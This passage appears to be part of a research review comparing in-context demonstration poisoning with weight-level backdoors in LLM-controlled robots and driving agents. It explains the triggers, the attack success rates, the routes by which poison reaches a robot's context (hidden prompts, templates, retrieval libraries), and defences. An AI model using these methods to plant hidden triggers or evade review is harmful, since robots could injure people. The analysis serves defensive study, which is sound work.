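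The invented example avoids this by giving the attacker's output a 10% probability under the real task. But if the same 10% applies to the new input, the real task will also sometimes produce the attacker's output by mistake, and the total probability can exceed the bound. The total is 0.82 in the first row of the table, where the bound is 0.80, and 0.15 in the last row, where the bound is 0.06.

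The proof also supports a weaker claim than the theorem. It shows that the ratio of the two beliefs, averaged over triggered inputs, is at least $R$, but the ratio for a single input can be lower. Suppose that $R$ is 0.25 and that the belief in the attack is 0.9 for one triggered input and 0.7 for another. The ratios are 0.11 and 0.43, and their average, 0.27, is above $R$. But the attack succeeds on the first input with probability 0.9, which exceeds the bound of 0.8.

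If the two beliefs add up to 1, the assumptions make $1/(1+R)$ the average success probability, so the probability for some inputs will normally be higher. This average also assumes that triggered inputs are typical of the inputs the model predicts. If the trigger in the new input strengthens the belief in the attack, as one would expect of a backdoor, the average will be higher than $1/(1+R)$.

Another assumption is that the two beliefs vary independently from one input to the next. They can't if they add up to 1, because one rises by as much as the other falls. This flaw matters less, since the inequality for the average ratio holds without the assumption.

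The attack's success rate can also differ from the probability that the model follows the attacker's rule. A model that always chooses its most probable output will follow the rule every time once that probability passes one half. In the worked example, the six ordinary clean examples reduce the bound from 0.80 to 0.52, which might not change any output.

There is little direct evidence for two concepts. Ren and colleagues ran one check, on OPT-1.3B. They replaced the poisoned examples with written instructions for the task and for the attacker's rule, and the model's output probabilities were similar. Examples and instructions can therefore have similar effects, but other theories would also predict this. The similarity also doesn't hold everywhere. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 followed the attacker's rule far more often when a sentence in the prompt stated it.

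The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than as a guarantee. Engineers shouldn't treat the $R$ they calculate for a robot's prompt as a safety margin.

### Whether every example counts equally

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can represent two rules at once. The researchers tested four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on tasks they could solve only with examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. One example followed a different rule from the rest. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the rules from the models' internal activity, and found both the correct and the corrupted rule in the intermediate layers. A preference between them appeared only in the late layers.

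However, the results are hard to reconcile with the formula. A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct. When the corruption made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. If all eight examples had equal weight, the seven correct ones should have easily outweighed the corrupted one. The effect also depended on the corrupted example's position, and Jiao and colleagues traced part of it to attention heads that gave some positions too much weight. Attention heads are components that control how much the model draws on each part of the prompt, and disabling a few of them improved performance by over 10%. The corrupted examples contained no trigger, so the experiment concerns conflicting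 evidence in general.

The order of the examples made a large difference in *DecodingTrust*. This is a problem for any theory that multiplies evidence, because a product is the same in any order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. If a Bayesian learner generates more data from its own predictions, its average prediction shouldn't change, because it has learned nothing new. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this requirement in some settings, mainly when they generated long sequences. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

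That rules out exact Bayesian inference, but an approximate version can still predict behaviour well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a particular persona, such as a narcissist. They modelled the odds $o$ that the model would adopt the persona after $N$ examples as

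$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting preference, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. Including a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, this matched behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. The model's answers changed slowly at first and then suddenly, around the point where the odds passed even.

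Diminishing returns make the attacker's job harder than the worked example suggests. Ignoring the clean examples, three poisoned examples at 0.1 each cancel a prior ratio of 1,000 if their evidence multiplies. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, another invented value, the attacker would need nine. The defender's clean examples would presumably lose strength in the same way. Bigelow and colleagues tested only prompts in which every example supported the same persona, so they didn't measure how the two effects combine in a mixed prompt.

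In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used a similar model to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. They found that the training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not Llama's ability to learn it from examples. In terms of $R$, safety training would raise the prior ratio and leave the effect of each poisoned example unchanged, so an attacker could compensate with more examples. But a good fit doesn't prove that a language model works by Bayesian inference. On synthetic data, the Bayesian curve was the best of four at predicting performance with more examples, but an ordinary logistic curve fitted the full data slightly better.

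### Gradient descent and random labels

A rival theory compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. According to this theory, the model's calculations on a prompt have the same effect as a few such steps, although the stored weights stay the same. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) showed that small, simplified transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, learn to do something very close to this on regression tasks. For a linear model with weights $W$, one step on $N$ examples is

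$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $Wx_i - y_i$ is the error on example $i$.

This account has mostly the same implications for poisoning as the Bayesian one. A clean example that the model already gets right has no error and adds nothing to the sum, whereas a poisoned example with a surprising output adds a lot. But the step is an average over all the examples, so even uninformative clean examples dilute the poison by increasing $N$. Under the Bayesian account, an example that both rules predict equally well has no effect. Researchers could compare the theories by keeping four poisoned examples fixed and gradually adding ordinary clean ones.

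It is doubtful that real LLMs work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi's *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that the supporting experiments trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas LLMs train on ordinary text. LLMs' answers also depend on the order of the examples, which wouldn't affect a gradient step on the whole set. In tests on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent changed the output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

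Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) raise a different challenge in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. For nearly all models, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The range of possible labels, the kind of text and the format mattered more than whether the labels were correct. If models largely ignore which label goes with which input, it is unclear why poisoning that pairing should work.

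According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the models had already learned these tasks, and the texts and format were enough to identify them. This fits the Bayesian account. Random labels remove one source of evidence but don't favor any other rule. They are about equally improbable under the real task and the attacker's rule, so the ratio $R$ hardly changes. Poisoned outputs do change $R$, because they all fit the attacker's rule.

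Labels sometimes mattered even in the original experiments, where GPT-J's classification performance fell by nearly 10% when every label was wrong. Later work found larger effects when the labels were changed consistently or the task was unfamiliar. Bigelow and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels for financial sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B learned the new meanings as it saw more examples. Jiao and colleagues used tasks that were impossible without the examples, and one wrong answer could do serious damage on those tasks.

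Checking that every example in a prompt is correct isn't enough to show that the prompt is safe. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples and gave each the correct answer for its new input. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and more altered examples.

### From labels to programs

All of this theory is about choosing an answer, usually one of a few labels. A robot's LLM instead writes a program, which may have many correct versions. The attacker's version often differs from a correct one in a single call, so the relevant probability is that of the LLM writing that call at that point in the program.

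An unfamiliar function name would be very improbable under the real task, so each poisoned demonstration could be stronger evidence than the 0.1 in the worked example implies. The finding that labels matter little probably doesn't apply here, because a model can recognise a negative review without examples, but can only learn from the prompt that a robot has a function called `slow_down`.

A more basic difficulty is that the model may not need to infer an attacker's rule. Suppose every demonstration with "slowly" in the instruction calls `slow_down`, and the others don't. The whole prompt fits a single innocent concept, that `slow_down` is this robot's function for moving slowly. The harmful behaviour is in the function's code, which the model doesn't have access to. Belief in the real task and belief in the attack would then be the same thing, and $R$ would have no clear meaning. The dual-learning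 hypothesis fits better when the call has no natural connection with the instruction, as when a colour word leads to a tampered map.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a different kind of poisoned context and suggests a more general condition. In its setting, an agent learns from a record of its past actions and rewards, and an attacker falsifies some of the rewards. Standard analyses still apply as long as the true average rewards are identifiable, meaning that they can be worked out from the corrupted data. A robot's prompt can fail to meet the equivalent condition. If `slow_down` appears in every demonstration that mentions going slowly, even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from the demonstrations alone that a safe program would use a different routine. It would need other information, such as a trusted list of functions or the code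 of `slow_down`.

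## How poisoned examples differ from poisoned weights

A developer who suspects that a robot's demonstrations are poisoned can delete them from the prompt. Changing the prompt does not remove a weight-level backdoor, because the attacker has trained it into the model's parameters. Researchers have built several such backdoors for models that control robots, and their experiments allow the two kinds of attack to be compared on similar tasks. A few of the attacks fall between the two kinds.

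### Weight-level backdoors in robot controllers

The attack in *From Prompt to Physical Action* needs only a small training set of about 500 clean samples and 300 poisoned ones. In the paper's test system, an LLM turns an instruction into a command in JSON, a structured text format, that sets a robot car's speed, turning rate and running time. The attacker fine-tunes the LLM with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file called an adapter, and then offers the adapter online. The poisoned samples pair the phrase "robot car" with a left turn, so "Move the car forward" moves the car forward, but "Move the robot car forward" turns it left.

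On average, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters turned left in 83% of triggered trials and handled more than 93% of ordinary commands correctly. The attack worked only when the poison was in the robot's JSON format. Poisoned sentences such as "Turn left" did not reliably affect the command that the control software then requested.

In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of trigger under the name BALD. Their attacker fine-tunes a model for driving or housework and publishes it. Users have good reason to download such a model, because general-purpose LLMs do poorly at these tasks. In a highway simulator, fine-tuning on clean data raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 68.8% to 100%.

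The word trigger is "in arcane parlance", a rare phrase of the kind used in BadChain. The researchers first tested it in in-context demonstrations, which is quicker than training, and then fine-tuned the model to respond to it. The trigger works only if someone breaks into the running system and adds the phrase to the model's input.

The scenario trigger needs no such access, because it is a situation in the robot's surroundings. For example, a gray trash bin in the road makes the model decide to accelerate.

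The knowledge trigger requires poisoning both the weights and the prompt. It targets systems that look up similar past cases in a database and add them to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker fine-tunes the model to respond to a phrase, then hides the phrase in a database entry that is otherwise correct. The entry describes a particular scene, so the system retrieves it and adds the phrase to the prompt when the robot encounters a similar scene.

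The table shows attack success rates on highway lane choices and on decisions about street scenes. False alarms are cases where a scene similar to the trigger, such as one with a green mailbox instead of the gray bin, set off the scenario backdoor. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues ran BadChain, which poisons only the prompt, on models fine-tuned on clean data.

| Model and test | Word | Scenario | Scenario false alarms | Knowledge | BadChain |
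|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, highway | 100% | 95.1% | 13.1% | 100% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5, street | 100% | 78.0% | 12.0% | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, highway | 100% | 74.2% | 22.6% | 96.8% | 48.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, street | 100% | 86.0% | 16.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| PaLM2, highway | 100% | 100% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 5.6% |
| PaLM2, street | 100% | 36.0% | 2.0% | 35.5% | 10.0% |

On street scenes, the knowledge attack succeeded at the same rate for all three models because it worked whenever the system retrieved a poisoned entry, which happened in 35.5% of cases. On the highway, the poisoned entry described a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, which was distinctive enough for the search to match reliably.

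Jiao and colleagues state that the scenario attack succeeds more than 65% of the time, but it succeeded only 36% of the time on PaLM2. The average over the six tests was 78.2%. In the VirtualHome simulator, where the harmful action was putting a knife on a bed, the word and knowledge attacks succeeded every time, the scenario attack 85% of the time and BadChain 20%.

The BadChain results are too narrow to support Jiao and colleagues' general conclusion that fine-tuning protects a model against poisoned demonstrations and that attacking the fine-tuning stage is much more effective. BadChain was designed for reasoning questions, and Jiao and colleagues give no rates for it on the same driving tasks without fine-tuning, so its low success rates could be due to the tasks as much as the fine-tuning. The contextual backdoor attack, which is tailored to robot programs, reached a success rate of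 82.5% in VirtualHome on a model without task-specific fine-tuning. Whether it would also work on a fine-tuned model is unknown.

#### Objects as triggers

In the contextual backdoor attack, the planted function uses the robot's own detector to find the trigger object. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents in which a single vision-language model looks at the camera image and chooses the next action, so the model itself has to learn to recognise the trigger from any angle. In one simulated home, an agent that sees a knife abandons its chore and puts the knife on the sofa. In another, it picks up a vase and drops it on the floor. These plans took nine steps on average.

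The training has two stages. The first mixes examples of ordinary chores with examples of the attack. The second, contrastive trigger learning, uses pairs of images from the same scene, one with the trigger object and one without. It trains the model to prefer the attacker's action when the object is present and the normal action when it is absent.

| Model and simulator | Attack success, first stage only | Attack success, both stages | False activations, first stage only | False activations, both stages |
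|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniGibson | 47.6% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ALFRED | 40.2% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, OmniGibson | 46.5% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, ALFRED | 69.0% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0% |

After both stages, the models completed between 18% and 34% of ordinary chores, slightly more than the same models did after clean fine-tuning. As with ProgPrompt, the robots were too unreliable for these results to show what an owner of a working robot would notice. All the tests were in simulation, and the OmniGibson images had boxes drawn around the objects, which made the knife easier to find.

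GPT-4o was harder to attack. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support the second stage for images, and the first stage alone initially produced no successful attacks. Zhan and colleagues then trained the model further on the moments when the trigger appears, which raised the success rate to 32.4% in OmniGibson and 55.8% in ALFRED.

#### A backdoor in a trained prompt

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, describe an attack from Binghamton University, earlier called Robo-Troj, that leaves the main LLM untouched. Many robots share a central model, and each robot has a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that the system places in front of the user's request. The robot's plan is

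$$y = F_W(P \oplus x)$$

where $F_W$ is the central model with weights $W$, $P$ is the soft prompt, $x$ is the request and $\oplus$ joins the two. The attacker trains only $P$. The result lies between the two kinds of backdoor: training creates it, but it enters the model as part of the input, and removing the soft prompt removes it. Unlike a demonstration, a soft prompt contains no words for anyone to check.

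The triggers are invented words such as "herical". On seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, they produced 97.3% to 100% of the steps in a plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, while ordinary requests almost never produced a harmful step. The attack can use many triggers at once. With 20 words chosen by an optimisation procedure, the weakest still scored 98.1%. With ten words chosen by hand, words that weren't triggers also set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. In a demonstration, a real robot arm carried out a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, but the researchers reported no success rate.

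Al Nahian and colleagues argue that normal performance hardly changes, because the average success rate over six household tasks rose slightly on each of the five models they tested in simulation. But success rates on some individual tasks changed much more. One model's success at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, and another's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who uses a robot mostly for one task might well notice a change of that size.

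### Access and cost

Liu and colleagues attack the prompt partly because, they argue, retraining a large model costs too much for most attackers. The newer experiments weaken that argument. The attack on the robot car needed 800 training samples and a small adapter, and each MuTRAP experiment on language models could run on a single graphics card. The contextual backdoor attack is still cheaper, at 80 model calls, but the price of training models of this size would deter few attackers.

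The more important difference is the kind of access each attack requires. An attacker can put a backdoor in the weights only by getting poisoned data into someone's training set or persuading someone to load a poisoned model, adapter or soft prompt. To put one in the prompt, the attacker must be able to change the demonstrations, and the robot attack also requires installing the planted function.

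Poisoning a model's weights is more complicated when the model is available only through an online service. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, and Zhan and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o. Both groups assume that the attacker then publishes the model for download, but a customer who fine-tunes a model this way doesn't receive its weights. Victims would have to send their requests through a service the attacker runs, and the attacker could put poisoned demonstrations in that service's hidden prompt instead.

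Either kind of attack can require less access at the moment of the attack, depending on its trigger. A user will eventually use an everyday word such as "slowly", whereas someone has to insert "herical". MuTRAP compares the attacks and describes its own activation as subtle and stealthy, but not that of the contextual backdoor attack. This distinction is hard to justify when the contextual trigger is an ordinary word. The knife that serves as a trigger in BEAT has the same advantage, since most kitchens contain one.

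### How much poison each attack needs

The main robot experiments poisoned four of eight demonstrations. Four is a small number, but it is half of the demonstrations, so anyone who reads the prompt will see poisoned examples. Poisoned training data contains more poisoned items, but they make up a much smaller share of the total.

The best evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the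 smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or roughly one in every 620,000. Because the attack doesn't need more poisoned documents when the training set is larger, they become harder to find by reading the text at random.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to robots, because producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than carrying out a plan with several steps. BEAT used roughly 800 single-step examples of the attack for Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson. BALD's word trigger needed poison in 7.5% of the fine-tuning data to reach nearly 100% attack success on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

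### When clean examples help the attacker

Clean demonstrations usually weaken an in-context backdoor, both in theory and in experiments. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean training data can strengthen a backdoor in a model's weights.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists didn't have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German at most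 4% of the time.

The effect also appeared in an image classifier much like the one in BadNets. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The classifier then mistook other patched digits for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (writing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so a learner can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists for other users show that it isn't the task. A small version, which treats the task and the trigger alike for simplicity, chooses weights $a$ for the task and $b$ for the trigger by minimising

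$$n_p(a+b-1)^2 + n_c\,a^2 + \lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which should score 1, and the second is the error on the clean ones, which should score 0. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the weights small. With $\lambda = 4$, an invented value, the scores are:

| Examples | Same task with trigger ($a+b$) | Same task without trigger ($a$) | Different task with trigger ($b$) |
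|---|---|---|---|
| 4 poisoned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 poisoned, 4 clean | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 poisoned, a very large number of clean | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same clean examples strengthen the backdoor in the last column and weaken it in the first. Clarke and colleagues tested the last column, since they trained on number lists and then asked for things like a short story. A robot's user gives the same kind of instruction that the demonstrations contain, so the first column applies, and the second covers false attacks. Liu and colleagues saw both rates fall as they added clean demonstrations. The results for prompts and weights may therefore seem to conflict mostly because the researchers measured different things.

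The results in BALD support this reading, because clean examples weakened a backdoor in the weights. Jiao and colleagues added near-miss scenes, such as a bin of another colour, paired with correct decisions. False alarms fell from 72% to 10%, but attack success also fell, from 80% to 18%. They then gave the trigger scenes and near-miss scenes different patterns of written reasoning, which raised attack success back to 78%, with 12% false alarms.

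*DecodingTrust* may be an exception to this pattern. GPT-4 followed the trigger "cf" more often when the prompt included clean negative reviews than when every example was poisoned, but those prompts also differed in how many labels were wrong.

The fine-tuning result from Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean data made little difference, is easier to reconcile with the others. For every harmful question with the trigger, their training set contained one without it, answered with a refusal. These refusals already provided the contrast that makes the trigger stand out, and the additional data were ordinary, harmless instructions.

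Someone who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. Adding clean demonstrations to a robot's prompt is still reasonable.

### Persistence and spread

To make their backdoor work with prompts it hadn't been trained on, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of clean and triggered examples by minimising

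$$L(\hat\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2$$

The first term is small when the new weights $\hat\theta$ give the chosen labels $y$ a high probability. The second term penalises distance from the original weights $\theta$, which helps the model keep its other abilities.

The backdoor was trained with one prompt format and tested with 12 others, which asked about the same film reviews in different words. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12, but results were less consistent on smaller models. Prompts with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher attack success, so a user who improves a prompt's accuracy may unknowingly strengthen the backdoor.

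Backdoors trained without the penalty didn't always carry over to new prompts. Kandpal and colleagues studied text classification, not robot control, but their result could help explain why the poisoned sentences in *From Prompt to Physical Action* had no effect once the software requested JSON.

BEAT's backdoor also kept working when the prompt changed. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT reword the agent's instructions without changing their meaning, attack success for Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson fell from 77.9% to 65.9%. In a separate test, adding a warning against harmful actions lowered it to 64.7%. Since neutral rewording had nearly the same effect, the warning's content may have contributed very little.

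Some prompts weaken a backdoor in a model's weights. Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into demonstrations with correct labels, and attack success fell substantially, though less in larger models. When two clean examples were added to the prompt in BALD's knowledge attack, PaLM2 mostly went back to normal decisions, but the attack on GPT-3.5 still worked almost every time with ten such examples.

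If a robot's owner notices strange behaviour and upgrades the LLM, the upgrade would remove a backdoor in the weights but might leave one in the in-context examples. That backdoor disappears only when the poisoned examples are removed.

Everyone who downloads a poisoned model file gets its backdoor, whereas poisoned demonstrations reach many users only if a hosted service or a popular robot skill includes them. MuTRAP's backdoor spreads more like poisoned demonstrations, since robots that use the same central model with a different soft prompt are unaffected.

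### Traces and repairs

Poisoned demonstrations are text, so an investigator can read them, remove them one at a time and see when the behaviour changes. But some systems choose new demonstrations for every request, and unless someone keeps the full prompts, the evidence is gone by the time the robot has misbehaved.

A weights file remains available, but a person can't read its contents. Comparing it with the publisher's original will expose a swapped file, but that doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Zhan and colleagues tried to separate BEAT's backdoor actions from normal ones by grouping the model's internal activity. The method was of little use because it flagged 45% of the backdoor actions and 35% of the normal ones.

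Weight-level backdoors can leave other traces. BALD's scenario attack makes the model write that a scene satisfies the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front" before it accelerates, and BEAT's agents mention a "KNIFE law". A text search of saved outputs could find these phrases. The contextual backdoor attack leaves only a call to a function with a harmless-sounding name. Damage to unrelated abilities can also reveal a weight-level backdoor. After Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-J a backdoor for film reviews, the model's score for translating German into English fell by more than half.

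The usual repair for weights is further training on clean data after the attack. The results vary widely:

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97% | 6% to 37%, depending on the text used |
| BEAT, Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.9% | 0% |
| BALD, word trigger on the highway | 100% | 58% |

Kandpal and colleagues needed only 500 training steps to remove a backdoor, compared with 400,000 to train such a model. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a language-switching backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. An owner therefore can't assume that a fixed amount of retraining is enough, and an owner without access to the weights can't retrain at all.

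Against an in-context backdoor, the owner has to check, replace or outnumber the poisoned demonstrations. Removing unusual words from the input helps only against unusual triggers, whether the backdoor is in the examples or the weights. In tests of BALD on street scenes, deleting the ten oddest words lowered the word trigger's success from 100% to 24%, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points and the system took almost eight times as long to run. The same defence lowered the scenario trigger's success only from 78% to 76%, and there is little reason to expect it to do better against the trigger "slowly". Checks on the finished program or command, such as having a second model compare it with the user's instruction, can be used against both kinds of backdoor.

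### Whether an in-context backdoor is a separate kind of attack

Prompt injection means getting text into an LLM's input that makes it do what the attacker wants. A software supply-chain attack compromises a component that the victim obtains from someone else. A sceptic could argue that an in-context backdoor is just one of these, or both together.

Al Nahian and colleagues describe the contextual backdoor attack as "prompt-level manipulation" that does not permanently change the model and that an owner can easily stop by changing or filtering the context. Poisoned examples can also be an indirect way of giving an instruction. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 followed the attacker's rule far more reliably when the prompt stated it directly. The robot attack also needs a planted function, and an attacker who can install one has already carried out a supply-chain attack, so ordinary controls on who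 may edit prompts and install software would prevent the whole attack.

Poisoned demonstrations don't need to contain an instruction, so a filter that searches for commands hidden in documents or web pages would find nothing to remove. Telling the model to trust the developer's text and treat everything else as data wouldn't help either, because demonstrations are normally part of the developer's text and the model is supposed to imitate them. The attacker's rule exists only in the pattern across several examples, so a reviewer who approves them one at a time can miss it. In ICLAttack, every example even had the correct label. Any test without the trigger will also miss the rule.

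A single attack can be a supply-chain attack, a prompt injection and a backdoor, because "supply chain" describes how the poison arrives, "prompt injection" describes where it enters the model, and "backdoor" describes how the system behaves afterwards. *From Prompt to Physical Action* calls its poisoned adapter a supply-chain attack, but the adapter is plainly a backdoor too.

The separate name is useful if it leads defenders to run tests they would otherwise skip. It is useful for text-only attacks, because finding the rule requires comparing demonstrations with one another and trying the same input with and without suspicious words. The case for a separate name is weaker for the robot attack as Liu and colleagues tested it. Their human reviewers knew nothing about in-context learning, yet caught 65% of the defective programs once they could see all the code. The attack's new element is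 its use of examples to make an LLM call a harmful function selectively. An attack that put the harm entirely in the program the LLM writes, with no planted function, would have a much stronger claim to being a separate kind of attack.

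## How poison could reach a robot's context, and what has been seen in deployed systems

Most experiments so far began with the poison already in the text that the LLM reads. Outside the laboratory, an attacker first has to put it there, and could try at least five places. The table lists who could write to each place, the closest test on a machine that moves, and any documented use against software agents (LLM systems that carry out tasks on a computer).

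| Route | Who could write to it | Closest test on a robot or driving system | Documented use against software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's hidden prompt | The vendor, its staff or an intruder | Simulated four-legged robots | None found |
| A shared prompt template | Whoever maintains the original | None found | None found |
| A library of retrieved examples | Contributors and the library's host | An LLM that plans a car's movements | None found |
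| An agent's memory of past tasks | Users, and anyone whose text the agent reads | None found | Attempts to plant product recommendations |
| Example code in downloadable skills | Anyone who publishes a skill | None found | Malicious skills |

### A vendor's hidden prompt

The best evidence for this route comes from the simulated four-legged robots described earlier. Obidov and colleagues hid a rule in the vendor's instructions, and the robots' controllers followed it.

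In their system, a laser scanner measures the room, and a separate tool turns the measurements into a short list of openings with their widths and distances. The LLM receives this list together with a record of the robot's recent moves, which helps it avoid going round in circles. It returns one command at a time. Under the hidden rule, if the record shows a clockwise turn, a sidestep to the right and a sidestep to the left, the next command must be an emergency stop:

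$$a_t = \begin{cases}\text{stop} & \text{if } T \text{ occurs in } H_t\\[4pt] \arg\max_a P(a \mid I, O_t, H_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the command at step $t$, $T$ is the trigger sequence, $H_t$ is the record of moves, $I$ is the ordinary task instruction and $O_t$ is the list of openings.

Across all 27 combinations of LLM, robot and room layout, the robot left the room in 240 of the 270 ordinary runs and in 1 of the 270 triggered runs.

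The researchers inserted the trigger sequence by hand, so it is unclear whether the rule would ever take effect without their help. A sidestep to the right followed by one to the left returns the robot to where it was, so a competent controller would seldom choose that pair. Obidov and colleagues' example prompt also calls the permitted command "turn_right", while the trigger contains "Turn Clockwise". If the robot's record used the names in that prompt, its own actions could never match the trigger exactly. An attacker can place a dog's picture beside a road, but has no obvious way to make the robot perform this sequence at a chosen moment.

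The rule is a plain sentence, so anyone who reads the prompt can find it. A rule that the model has to infer from a pattern across several examples is harder to find but less dependable, as the failed trials and false attacks in the contextual backdoor experiments showed. A vendor whose customers can't read the prompt therefore has little reason to use poisoned examples, unless the platform that hosts the service inspects prompts. Poisoned examples make more sense on the other routes, where outsiders or the model's safety training might catch an explicit instruction.

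### A shared prompt template

Developers often start from a prompt that someone else wrote, such as one in a tutorial or code repository. Anyone who maintains the original, or gets a change accepted into it, can therefore put text into the prompts of developers who copy it. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) direct developers to sample prompts for Google's robot model and to code that controls Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with these samples, but they show how one file could reach many robots.

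A search found no experiment that poisoned a shared template for a robot. The nearest parallel concerns AGENTS.md, a text file from which software agents take instructions. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how a rogue file of this kind can lead agents to run harmful software. The agents follow the text because of the file's name and location, much as a robot's LLM follows whatever is in the place reserved for demonstrations.

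Many people can read a public template, so someone would probably soon notice and remove an explicit rule to crash the vehicle. Poisoned demonstrations would be harder to notice. A repository that also supplies the robot's software could install the planted function that the demonstrations call.

### A library of retrieved examples

Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation take the examples for each prompt from a library that outside contributors or the hosting company may be able to change. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested this route on Agent-Driver, an LLM system that plans a car's movements using 23,000 recorded driving experiences. They added 20 poisoned records, each of which paired a trigger phrase with a harmful action such as a sudden stop.

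In the main robot experiments, the attacker had to poison half of the demonstrations. Retrieval makes that much easier, because the poisoned share of the library can be tiny if the search returns the poisoned records when the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues therefore designed the trigger mainly to control what the search returns.

The search converts every record and every new query into an embedding and returns the records closest to the query. The attacker looks for a phrase that moves any query into a part of the embedding space where there are no ordinary records. In slightly condensed form, the phrase $x_t$ should minimise

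$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert E(q\oplus x_t)-c_n\rVert+\lambda\,\lVert E(q\oplus x_t)-\bar{E}\rVert\right)$$

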